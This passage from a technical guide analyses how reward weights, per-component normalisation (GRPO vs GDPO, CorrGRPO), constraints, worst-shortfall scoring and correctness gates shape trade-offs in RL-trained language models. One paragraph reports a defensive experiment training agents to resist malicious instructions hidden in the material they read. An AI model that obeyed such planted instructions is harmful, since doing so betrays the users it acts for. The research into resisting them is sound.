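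When there are only two components, influence cannot distinguish between them at an action where the composite Q-value peaks, unless the action is at the limit of its range. The components' weighted slopes cancel at the peak, so their influences are equal whatever the weights. Influence is more informative with three or more components, or early in training.

MacGlashan and colleagues used these tools on a simulated two-legged robot that had to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the predicted reward for moving forward was close to zero. The robot often stood still. When they started the weight on the falling penalty at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, the robot made significantly more early progress on average over ten trials.

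In a second case, the cause was missing information in the agent's observations, not the weights. After a simulated spacecraft touched down, the agent's predictions of its landing reward were wrong. The simulator waits many steps before giving that reward, and the observations don't change during the wait, so they don't show how much time has passed. Adding a timer to the observations markedly improved the predictions.

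The separate estimates describe only the current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that putting new weights into the sum does not predict what a policy retrained with those weights would do. The influence measure also needs a Q-function, which the method in the next part does not learn. With that method, an engineer can instead log how much each component adds to the score used to update the policy.

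### How training can change the weights

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train language models. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

*GDPO* illustrates a side effect with two answers and two pass-or-fail components. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, because doubling the gap also doubles the standard deviation. An answer that passes both components therefore gets no more reinforcement than an answer that passes one.

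GRPO divides all the reward components for a prompt by the same number, so it preserves the exchange rate between metrics within that prompt. The number varies between prompts, so the exchange rate can change across them. Suppose two answers to one prompt differ only by 1 unit of metric 1, and two answers to another differ only by 10 units of metric 2. With equal weights, the advantages are ±0.71 for both prompts. GRPO therefore treats an update as break-even if it shifts the model equally far towards the better answer on the first prompt and the worse answer on the second, even though it loses 10 units of metric 2 for every unit of metric 1 gained. Such updates can happen because the same parameters produce the answers to both prompts.

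Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward component separately by subtracting its group average and dividing by its group standard deviation σ. It then multiplies each result by the component's weight and adds them together. Totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, twice as large as those for totals of 0 and 1. A final step rescales the whole batch, which doesn't affect the balance between components.

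However, separate normalisation changes the exchange rate within a prompt. One unit of component 1 now adds w1/σ1 to the advantage, and one unit of component 2 adds w2/σ2. The effective exchange rate is

(w1/σ1) / (w2/σ2).

With equal weights and spreads of 0.1 and 10, one unit of component 1 offsets 100 units of component 2.

This can make a safe-looking reward produce a steep trade. Suppose every answer in a group resembles either policy A or policy B, and the weight on metric 1 is 0.60. The implied exchange rate is 1.5, well within a trade-off limit of 5. But metric 2 varies ten times as much as metric 1 between these answers, so the effective rate is 15. B loses 10 units of metric 2 for each unit it gains on metric 1, which is below that rate, so training moves the policy towards B even though the composite reward falls from 100 to 96.6. The weight at which training switches from A to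 B has dropped from 0.909 to 0.5.

The effective rate also changes as the model learns. Suppose each group has 16 answers, scored on two equally weighted pass-or-fail components, correctness and format. While half the answers pass each component, the two count equally. Later, 15 answers may pass on format while only 8 are correct. The standard deviations are then 0.25 for format and 0.52 for correctness, so a format failure lowers an answer's advantage by 4 and a wrong answer lowers it by 1.9. An engineer should log each component's standard deviation during training, recalculate the effective rate and compare it with the limit.

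A weight also has no effect if the code multiplies a component by it before normalising the component, because doubling a component also doubles its spread. *GDPO* applies the weights after normalising.

One way to stop the drift is to divide by spreads fixed in advance. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with frozen reference statistics for a model that answers medical questions. It then adjusts the weights during training according to difficulty, risk and redundancy, so the exchange rate still changes, but by a rule an engineer can inspect.

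The method of averaging the training loss can also shift the balance between metrics. Verma describes two methods. One counts every token equally, so an answer of 4,000 tokens has ten times the weight of one with 400. The other averages within each answer first, which gives both answers the same weight. When one metric depends mostly on long answers and another on short ones, the choice of method changes the metrics' relative weight even if the reward function stays the same.

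### A worked diagnosis: shorter answers to mathematics problems

The main experiment in *GDPO*, by researchers at NVIDIA, is a good case for the four tests. They trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. An answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. The researchers also tried lower weights on length, down to 0.25. These are the results on AIME, a hard American competition:

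| Policy | Weight on length | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% |
| GDPO | 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% |

With equal weights, GRPO lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points and the share of overlong answers by 83.5 points. Under this reward function, the trade raised the average composite reward by about 0.78 (0.835 − 0.052). With the weight on accuracy kept at 1, the trade would have lowered the reward only if the weight on length had been below about 0.06 (5.2/83.5).

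This may explain why lowering the weight had so little effect. Under GRPO, even a weight of 0.25, four times the break-even weight, raised the share of overlong answers only from 2.1 to 4.9 percent. The share was 2.5 percent at a weight of 0.75 and 2.3 percent at 0.5. Accuracy on AIME improved from 50.2 to 53.3 percent, so the lower weight had part of its intended effect there, but average accuracy over all five mathematics benchmarks rose by only half a point.

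*GDPO* has a different explanation, mentioned earlier: the model concentrates on length because it is the easier objective. In a smaller model, the length reward was close to its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped. Both explanations could be right. A run with a weight of 0.03 would help to separate them, because overlong answers should return in large numbers if the weight was the main reason. (The break-even figure is rough, since it comes from AIME and not from the training problems.)

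The proxy test finds no problem here because the reward components measure the same things as the metrics. But the training also contributed to the loss. With equal weights, GDPO produced a policy that was more accurate than GRPO's and had fewer overlong answers, so it would score higher under any positive weights. At least 2.9 of the 5.2 points that GRPO lost were therefore avoidable. Training can be part of the cause even when the composite reward rises, so the engineer should also look for a better policy trained on the same reward.

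The effect was larger for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GRPO reduced its accuracy on AIME from 29.8 to 23.1 percent, while GDPO kept it at 29.4 percent with fewer overlong answers. After about 400 steps of GRPO, correctness began to fall while the longest answers grew longer, a change that no sensible weighting of correctness and length would reward. But AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the 6.3-point gap between the two methods is about two questions. Ruling out chance would require repeated training runs.

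The last step is to check whether accuracy and length really conflicted. When the researchers gave the length point only for correct answers, a change the next section examines, GDPO reached 57.7 percent accuracy with 12.3 percent of answers over the limit. The resulting model was more accurate than the original and kept most of the gain on length, so at most the last 12 percentage points of that gain depended on losing accuracy.

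*GDPO* reports that the weights behaved more predictably with this changed reward. This was true of GRPO, where the share of overlong answers rose from 29.2 to 38.3, 43.8 and 51.2 percent as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25. With the GDPO method, the share rose from 12.3 to 31.9 percent when the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, then hardly changed at lower weights. An engineer who wanted a share between those two would need to try weights between 0.75 and 1, with several seeds.

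### Whether separate normalisation helps elsewhere

In a second experiment, the NVIDIA researchers trained Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. They repeated each setting five times. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO averaged 32.8 percent accuracy and 80.7 percent correct format, against 30.2 and 76.3 percent for GRPO. They also ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which would remove the distortion between prompts. Accuracy was 29.3 percent, but no answers had the correct format. Tests without the division are therefore useful for diagnosis, but removing it by default isn't safe.

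On programming tasks with three rewards, GDPO passed about the same share of tests as the other method, but its programs had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often.

In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with their own, which keeps GRPO's weighted total but divides it by a number based on the correlations between components rather than their sizes. The exchange rate within a prompt stays at its stated value. In the earlier example with two prompts, the advantages become ±0.5 and ±5, so the loss of 10 units again counts ten times as much as the gain of 1.

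They trained Qwen models on 2,641 programming problems with a reward with seven components. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7 billion | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

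GDPO scored about the same as GRPO except on the largest model, where it scored 1.6 points higher. CorrGRPO came first at every size, but some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In a separate tool-calling test with 80 examples, two of its three gains over GRPO amounted to about one example each.

The programming results also contain an apparent steep trade that may not be real. With GRPO, the model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 6.6 percent of the test problems, up from 3.1 percent, but the share of its working programs that ran faster than a reference solution fell from 59 to 40 percent. The test had 228 problems, so the 59 percent is based on 7 working programs and the 40 percent on 15. The newly solved problems may also have reference solutions that are hard to beat. An engineer should compare speed on problems that both policies solve before looking for a cause.

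The clearest sign that a training fault can cause a bad trade comes from a security experiment by Hu and colleagues. They rewarded agents equally for completing a user's task and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. On a benchmark it had not trained on, a model with 7 billion parameters completed 64.8 percent of ordinary tasks before GRPO training and 30.0 percent after it. With the same reward, it completed 59.8 percent after CorrGRPO training. On another unseen benchmark, 6.2 percent of attacks succeeded against the CorrGRPO agent, compared with 13.5 percent for the GRPO agent. Most of the drop in completed tasks under GRPO was therefore unnecessary for security, unless the two runs differed by chance.

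Ye and colleagues found a similarly large effect in captioning, this time in favour of GDPO. With ordinary GRPO, the same three rewards left the model worse than before training. It scored 67.0 on CaptionQA, compared with 75.0 under GDPO's separate normalisation.

Verma normalised the five components of his search agent's reward separately, using a method he also calls GDPO but developed independently of NVIDIA's. But none of his four versions beat his earlier agent, for which he had added the components together before normalising. He reports that the correctness signal became diluted.

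The evidence is too weak to call this a clean negative result, as he does. He did not measure the first version's best result, the second version was unstable and crashed, and the third ran out of memory around step 213. Only the fourth, which learned nothing in about 250 steps, is a fairly direct test, but it also changed how the components entered the reward.

Verma blames correlation between the components, since an agent that searches well tends to give better answers but also to incur higher search costs. A simpler explanation may be the effective exchange rate. If correctness has a spread of 0.4 and a search penalty has a spread of 0.02, then in a plain sum with equal weights, a typical difference in correctness counts twenty times as much as one in the penalty. After separate normalisation they count the same, so a penalty meant to have a small effect can cancel the reward for a better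 answer.

This would also explain why his result differs from NVIDIA's. Separate normalisation increases the influence of components with small spreads, which helps when those components matter and does harm when they were meant to be minor. Verma could test this by multiplying each normalised component by its original spread, measured once at the start of training. If the agent then learned, the change in effective weights would be the likely cause. If it still failed, his explanation would look more plausible.

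## Changing the reward and testing again

Before retraining, the engineer should write down what the diagnosis predicts will happen when the reward changes. If the weights caused a steep trade, correcting them should remove it. If the trade persists, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. Each change can also create a new fault, so the engineer has to check for new faults when retesting.

### Rescaling to the limit

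Rescaling is the remedy for weights or units that make a steep trade pay. Suppose the baselines are again 1,000 and 50, and people accept a loss of at most 3 percent of metric 2 for each 1 percent gained on metric 1. The weights then have to satisfy

(w1 × 1,000)/(w2 × 50) = 3, so w1/w2 = 0.15.

With w1 at 0.15 and w2 at 1, a 1 percent gain on metric 1 adds 1.5 points and a 3 percent loss on metric 2 subtracts 1.5. The old trade, a 10 percent loss on metric 2 for a 1 percent gain on metric 1, now lowers the score by 3.5 points instead of raising it by 5. If retrained policies still make that trade, the problem is probably in the training.

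The ratio is right only at the baselines, since the percentage rate shifts as the levels move. If metric 2 fell to 25, the rate would double to 6. The engineer can recalculate the weights when the levels move, or use logarithms:

score = 3 × ln(metric 1) + ln(metric 2).

A 1 percent gain on metric 1 then offsets a loss of about 3 percent on metric 2, whatever the levels of the two metrics. But both metrics have to stay above zero, and applying a nonlinear formula to totals makes training harder, as explained earlier.

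Changing a weight to fix the exchange rate between one pair of metrics also changes the rates for other pairs. If metric 3 has a weight of 1, lowering w1 from 1 to 0.15 lets the policy give up about 6.7 units of metric 1 for each unit of metric 3 without lowering its total reward, up from 1 unit before. Raising w2 instead doesn't affect that rate, but it lets the policy give up more of metric 3 for each unit of metric 2. The engineer should therefore recalculate the whole table of exchange rates, not just the rate for the pair that failed.

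### Caps and diminishing returns

A cap suits a reward component that is useful only up to some level. For example, policy A scores 100 on both metrics, while policy B scores 101 on metric 1 and 90 on metric 2. With weights of 0.92 on metric 1 and 0.08 on metric 2, B's reward is 0.12 points higher than A's. If the reward counts metric 1 only up to 100.5, B loses 0.46 points and A wins by 0.34. Any cap below about 100.87 gives A the higher reward. If the diagnosis is right, metric 2 should recover after retraining with the cap.

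The new fault is that losses above the cap don't lower the reward, as with any clipped component. A small change to the cap can also change behaviour abruptly. Raising it from 100.86 to 100.88 changes the best policy from A to B. Diminishing returns, as in the logarithmic score, avoid a sharp corner in the reward, but the best policy still switches abruptly when A and B are the only options.

### Constraints and their price

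A constraint suits a metric with a minimum level that people refuse to trade away. The engineer maximises metric 1 while keeping the average of metric 2 above a floor. Training usually enforces the floor with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a weight that changes during training:

score = metric 1 + λ × (metric 2 − floor).

The multiplier rises while metric 2 is below the floor and falls while metric 2 is above it, but it never drops below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows this pattern in a language model with a limit on harmful answers, where the multiplier rose until the model met the limit and then fell. Loosening the limit made the model more helpful but also more harmful.

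Once training settles, one unit of metric 2 is worth λ units of metric 1, so the exchange rate is 1/λ raw units of metric 2 per unit of metric 1. The engineer can compare this rate with the trade-off limit. On the smooth front from earlier, where gaining t units of metric 1 loses 10t² units of metric 2, a floor of 97.5 allows a gain of 0.5. The multiplier λ then settles at 0.1, so the last small part of the gain loses 10 units of metric 2 per unit of metric 1. A rate of 10 exceeds a limit of 5, so with that limit the floor is too low even though the policy satisfies it. Raising the floor to about 99.4 brings λ to 0.2 and the rate to 5.

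If A and B are the only options, a policy can exactly meet a floor of 95 on the average by behaving like B in half its runs, but those runs end at 90. Where each run matters, the constraint should limit the share of runs that fall below 95.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied an early version of this approach for language models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations and rewarded it for overlap with a reference reply and for matching the reply's intent. As either reward rose, an average of other measures of text quality improved at first and then declined. They called the turning point a proxy point and used it as a constraint.

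Two of the constrained methods that Moskovitz and colleagues tested beat fixed weights tuned with the same number of preliminary runs. The better one aimed to hit the proxy points exactly. Moving the thresholds 10 percent up or down made the results worse, so a badly placed constraint can lose much of the benefit. A method that maximised both rewards while keeping each from exceeding its proxy point did less well, which they attribute to unstable training. The experiments used one small model, two rewards and no human raters.

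More recent work has tested constraints on larger models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that plans routes for a car. The constraints required it to avoid collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction 99 percent of the time. The table shows results on difficult real scenes. The best possible score is 1.

| Training | Progress along the route | Stays on the drivable area | Overall score |
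|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.836 | 0.789 | 0.651 |
| Equal weights | 0.968 | 0.625 | 0.445 |
| Weight of 0.8 on the drivable area | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.463 |
| The same weight, separate normalisation | 0.890 | 0.765 | 0.623 |
| Overall score as the reward | 0.944 | 0.800 | 0.612 |
| Multipliers | 0.868 | 0.887 | 0.743 |
| Multipliers, separate normalisation | 0.796 | 0.928 | 0.774 |

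With equal weights, the model made more progress but left the drivable area far more often. The constraints reversed that trade-off, though the model still missed the 99 percent target. In a second test on synthetic scenes, the last method scored 0.516, up from 0.444 before training. The same constraints with PPO, an older training algorithm, reached 0.536, so the benefit does not depend on GRPO.

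In the row where staying on the drivable area had a weight of 0.8, its score fell by 0.146, which subtracts about 0.12 from the composite reward. Progress and comfort together had a weight of 0.05, so they could not have made up the difference. The weights therefore don't explain the trade on these scenes, and the fault lies in the training or in how well the policy performed on scenes harder than those it trained on.

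The same distortion can affect the multipliers. Without separate normalisation, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum while the model kept missing the target. The engineer should log each multiplier's effective size after normalisation before interpreting it as a trade-off rate between metrics.

The same researchers trained models on school mathematics problems, with short answers as the main reward and correctness as a constraint. The 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7 percent right with 257 tokens per answer. Under GDPO without the constraint, its answers were about half as long, at 127 tokens, but it got only 76.8 percent right.

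Sometimes adding a constraint shows that a policy can improve on one metric without losing on the other. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), a policy that chose between two candidate answers had to maximise safety while meeting a minimum helpfulness score of −0.647. Helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648 and safety from −1.90 to −1.60, and the policy also met the minimum on held-out prompts. Learned reward models produced these scores, so people might judge the answers differently.

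A constraint can introduce its own jump. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if the policy stays fixed and the multiplier has a maximum, the multiplier's exact best value switches from zero to that maximum at the constraint boundary. With a floor of 95, the multiplier is zero when the average is 95.1 and at its maximum when the average is 94.9. Entropy regularization of the policy doesn't smooth this switch.

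Most algorithms change the multiplier gradually instead, but then it can react too late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that this makes training oscillate and overshoot, so the policy breaks the constraint during training. An engineer who stops an oscillating run at an arbitrary step may get a policy above or below the floor. Stooke and colleagues made the multiplier respond to the current violation's size and trend. Yu and colleagues replace the switch with a continuous response that can begin before the policy reaches the limit. On a benchmark of visual tasks, their method earned more reward than the human baseline in six of eighteen settings while staying within the cost limits.

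### Scoring by the worst shortfall

None of these changes will reliably produce policy C (100.4, 95.5), which lies in a dent between A and B. Worst-shortfall scoring, also called Tchebycheff scoring, can. It measures how far each metric falls short of an ideal level, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and counts only the largest:

score = −max(w1 × (ideal 1 − metric 1), w2 × (ideal 2 − metric 2)).

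Suppose the ideal levels are 101 and 100, with w1 at 10 and w2 at 1.

| Policy | Weighted shortfall on metric 1 | Weighted shortfall on metric 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |

C is the best here and stays the best for any w1 between 4.5 and 16.7. If the dent caused the jump, a new weight sweep should produce C between A and B, and metric 2 should fall by 4.5 units and then by 5.5, instead of by 10 at once.

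However, this change fixes the jump but not a steep trade. Moving from A to C still loses 11.25 units of metric 2 per unit gained. The weights also no longer set an exchange rate, because a metric can decline without lowering the score until its shortfall becomes the worst. At C, for example, metric 2 could fall from 95.5 to 94 without lowering the score. Adding a small weighted sum to the score would penalize that loss.

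*Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses this kind of score to improve the software around language model agents, states that it rejects changes that improve one objective at the expense of the other. That is too strong as a general rule, since moving from A to C loses on metric 2 but still improves the score from −10 to −6. The experiments were also a weak test of the rule, because on one benchmark a single version of the software ended up best on both objectives.

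The ideal levels can also change the ranking, because engineers seldom know them in advance. Jiang and colleagues use a moving estimate based on the results so far. Suppose a new policy reaches 102 on metric 1, raising the first ideal level from 101 to 102. The worst shortfalls become 20 for A, 10 for B and 16 for C, so B replaces C as the best of the three even though the weights are unchanged.

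The score is also hard to train on. In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) explain that each update follows only the worst objective, so its direction can change abruptly when another objective becomes the worst. According to *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), the number of steps needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many steps.

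Smoothing the maximum helps. Jiang and colleagues found that the smoothed version was the most robust of the scores they tried on strongly dented fronts. But with too much smoothing, the score behaves like a weighted sum again and training cannot reach C. Murillo-González and colleagues therefore adjust the smoothing during training, increasing it when the objectives pull the policy in conflicting directions.

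### A gate on secondary rewards

Verma repaired his search agent's reward with a correctness gate, which makes the secondary terms (grounding and the penalties) count only to the extent that the answer is correct:

reward = F1 + g × (grounding − search and format penalties), where g = F1 × σ(F1).

F1 is the word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

| F1 | Gate value g | Share of its highest value |
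|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 43% |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 100% |

Verma prefers this smooth gate to an on-off switch because a nearly correct answer still earns some reward for being grounded. But a wrong answer that shares half its words with the right one also keeps 43 percent of the secondary reward.

The gate also shrinks penalties, so an agent whose answer is completely wrong can search any number of times without losing points. If the penalties on a correct answer exceed its grounding points by more than 1.37, the answer earns less than a completely wrong one. Elsewhere in his book, Verma sensibly advises leaving penalties for invalid format, unsafe actions and repeated actions outside the gate, although his own formula gates the penalty for malformed searches.

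He completed four tests of the design:

| Change to the gated setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove all secondary terms | Collapsed into repeated searching; Verma stopped the run near step 600 |
| Remove the gate | Kept running, but results declined |
| Replace the gate with a constant | Worst of the tests, in his ranking |
| Keep the gate, remove a safeguard that preserves variety in the agent's choices | Kept running, but erratically, and got worse at questions needing several searches |

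These results support the gate only weakly, because Verma summarises them in words rather than scores. The third test also resembles the second. It multiplies the secondary terms by a constant, which gives another plain weighted sum, so both tests compare a weighted sum with the gate, using different weights.

The gate fails when nearly every answer is wrong. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of overlapping with the correct one, about 85 percent of groups of 16 answers contain no overlap. Every answer in such a group earns zero from both parts of the formula, so the model learns nothing from the group. Verma suggests training on examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions. The driving experiment shows a similar problem, since its overall score falls to zero after any serious violation. Using that score directly as the reward left the model worse than before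 training.

*GDPO* used an on-off gate that let only correct answers earn the length point, and the gate's effect depended on the training algorithm. Under GDPO, it raised accuracy from 68.9 to 70.3 percent, averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks. Under GRPO, it raised the share of overlong answers from 0.9 to 10.7 percent without improving accuracy, which stayed at 68.3 percent. A likely reason for the longer answers is that wrong answers now earned nothing for being short. An engineer could check this by comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers.

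### Whether reweighting only moves the problem

A large enough weight on correctness stops the agent from gaining reward by replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer adds W points and the secondary terms can vary by at most R points per answer. The replacement loses W and gains at most R, so it can't increase the total reward if W is greater than R. Verma argues that changing the weights only moves the fault, because the agent can always collect some mix of secondary points without being right, but that is wrong for this important kind of trade. With a graded measure such as F1, a loss can still increase the total reward, but only if it is smaller than R/W, which is 0.1 when R is 0.5 and W is 5.

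This guarantee covers one answer at a time, but a training update changes many. Suppose an agent answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, and an update makes one of those answers wrong while raising the secondary score of the other 99 by 0.2 each. Under the plain sum, the higher secondary scores add 19.8 points, so W has to be about 20 to prevent the trade. Under the gate, only the 29 remaining right answers count, so they add 29 × 0.731 × 0.2, or about 4.2 points. The lost answer was worth at most 1.4 points if its secondary score was no higher than 0.5. The gate therefore reduces the gain from this trade but doesn't prevent it, contrary to Verma's claim that the model can no longer make it.

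His argument is stronger for questions the agent always gets wrong. W then adds nothing to any answer's reward, so the rewards in the group differ only in the secondary terms. GRPO's normalisation turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages, whatever the value of W. With the gate, all those answers earn zero and the group has no effect. This could also help explain why a weight of 0.8 did so little in the driving experiment.

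A very large W can also harm learning. In a group with both right and wrong answers, W makes up most of the standard deviation, so differences in grounding have almost no influence. Verma's run without any secondary terms, the extreme case, collapsed.

A direct test would be to train agents on the plain sum with correctness weights of 1, 3, 10 and 30, and on the gated reward, using several seeds for each. If Verma is right, accuracy should fall at every weight as the agent collects different secondary points. If the bound matters more, accuracy should stop falling above some weight. His four tests do not include this comparison.

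### The retest

1. Use the original baseline and trade-off limits. If metric 2 recovers from 90 to 95, it looks like a success next to the faulty policy but is still 5 units below the baseline.
2. Use the same held-out metrics, and add one for the fault that the change might create. For a gate, that could be the number of searches on wrong answers.
3. Use enough new test questions to see the difference. Verma gives a margin of about 4.4 points either way for an accuracy near 50 percent measured on 500 questions.
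4. Train with fresh seeds, under both the old reward and the new one. An engineer who noticed the trade in one unlucky run will probably see an improvement on retraining even if the reward stays the same. If the trade appeared in one run in five, it takes 14 clean runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent.
5. Compare the results with the written prediction. If metric 2 recovers but the component blamed for the loss hasn't changed, something else probably caused the recovery.
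6. Look for new jumps at every gate, cap and constraint by training with slightly different settings. For a floor of 95, that means floors of 94 and 96 as well, with a separate plot of each run.
7. Repeat the graded choices near the trade-off limit. The new policy may have avoided the old trade only because training never offered it again.
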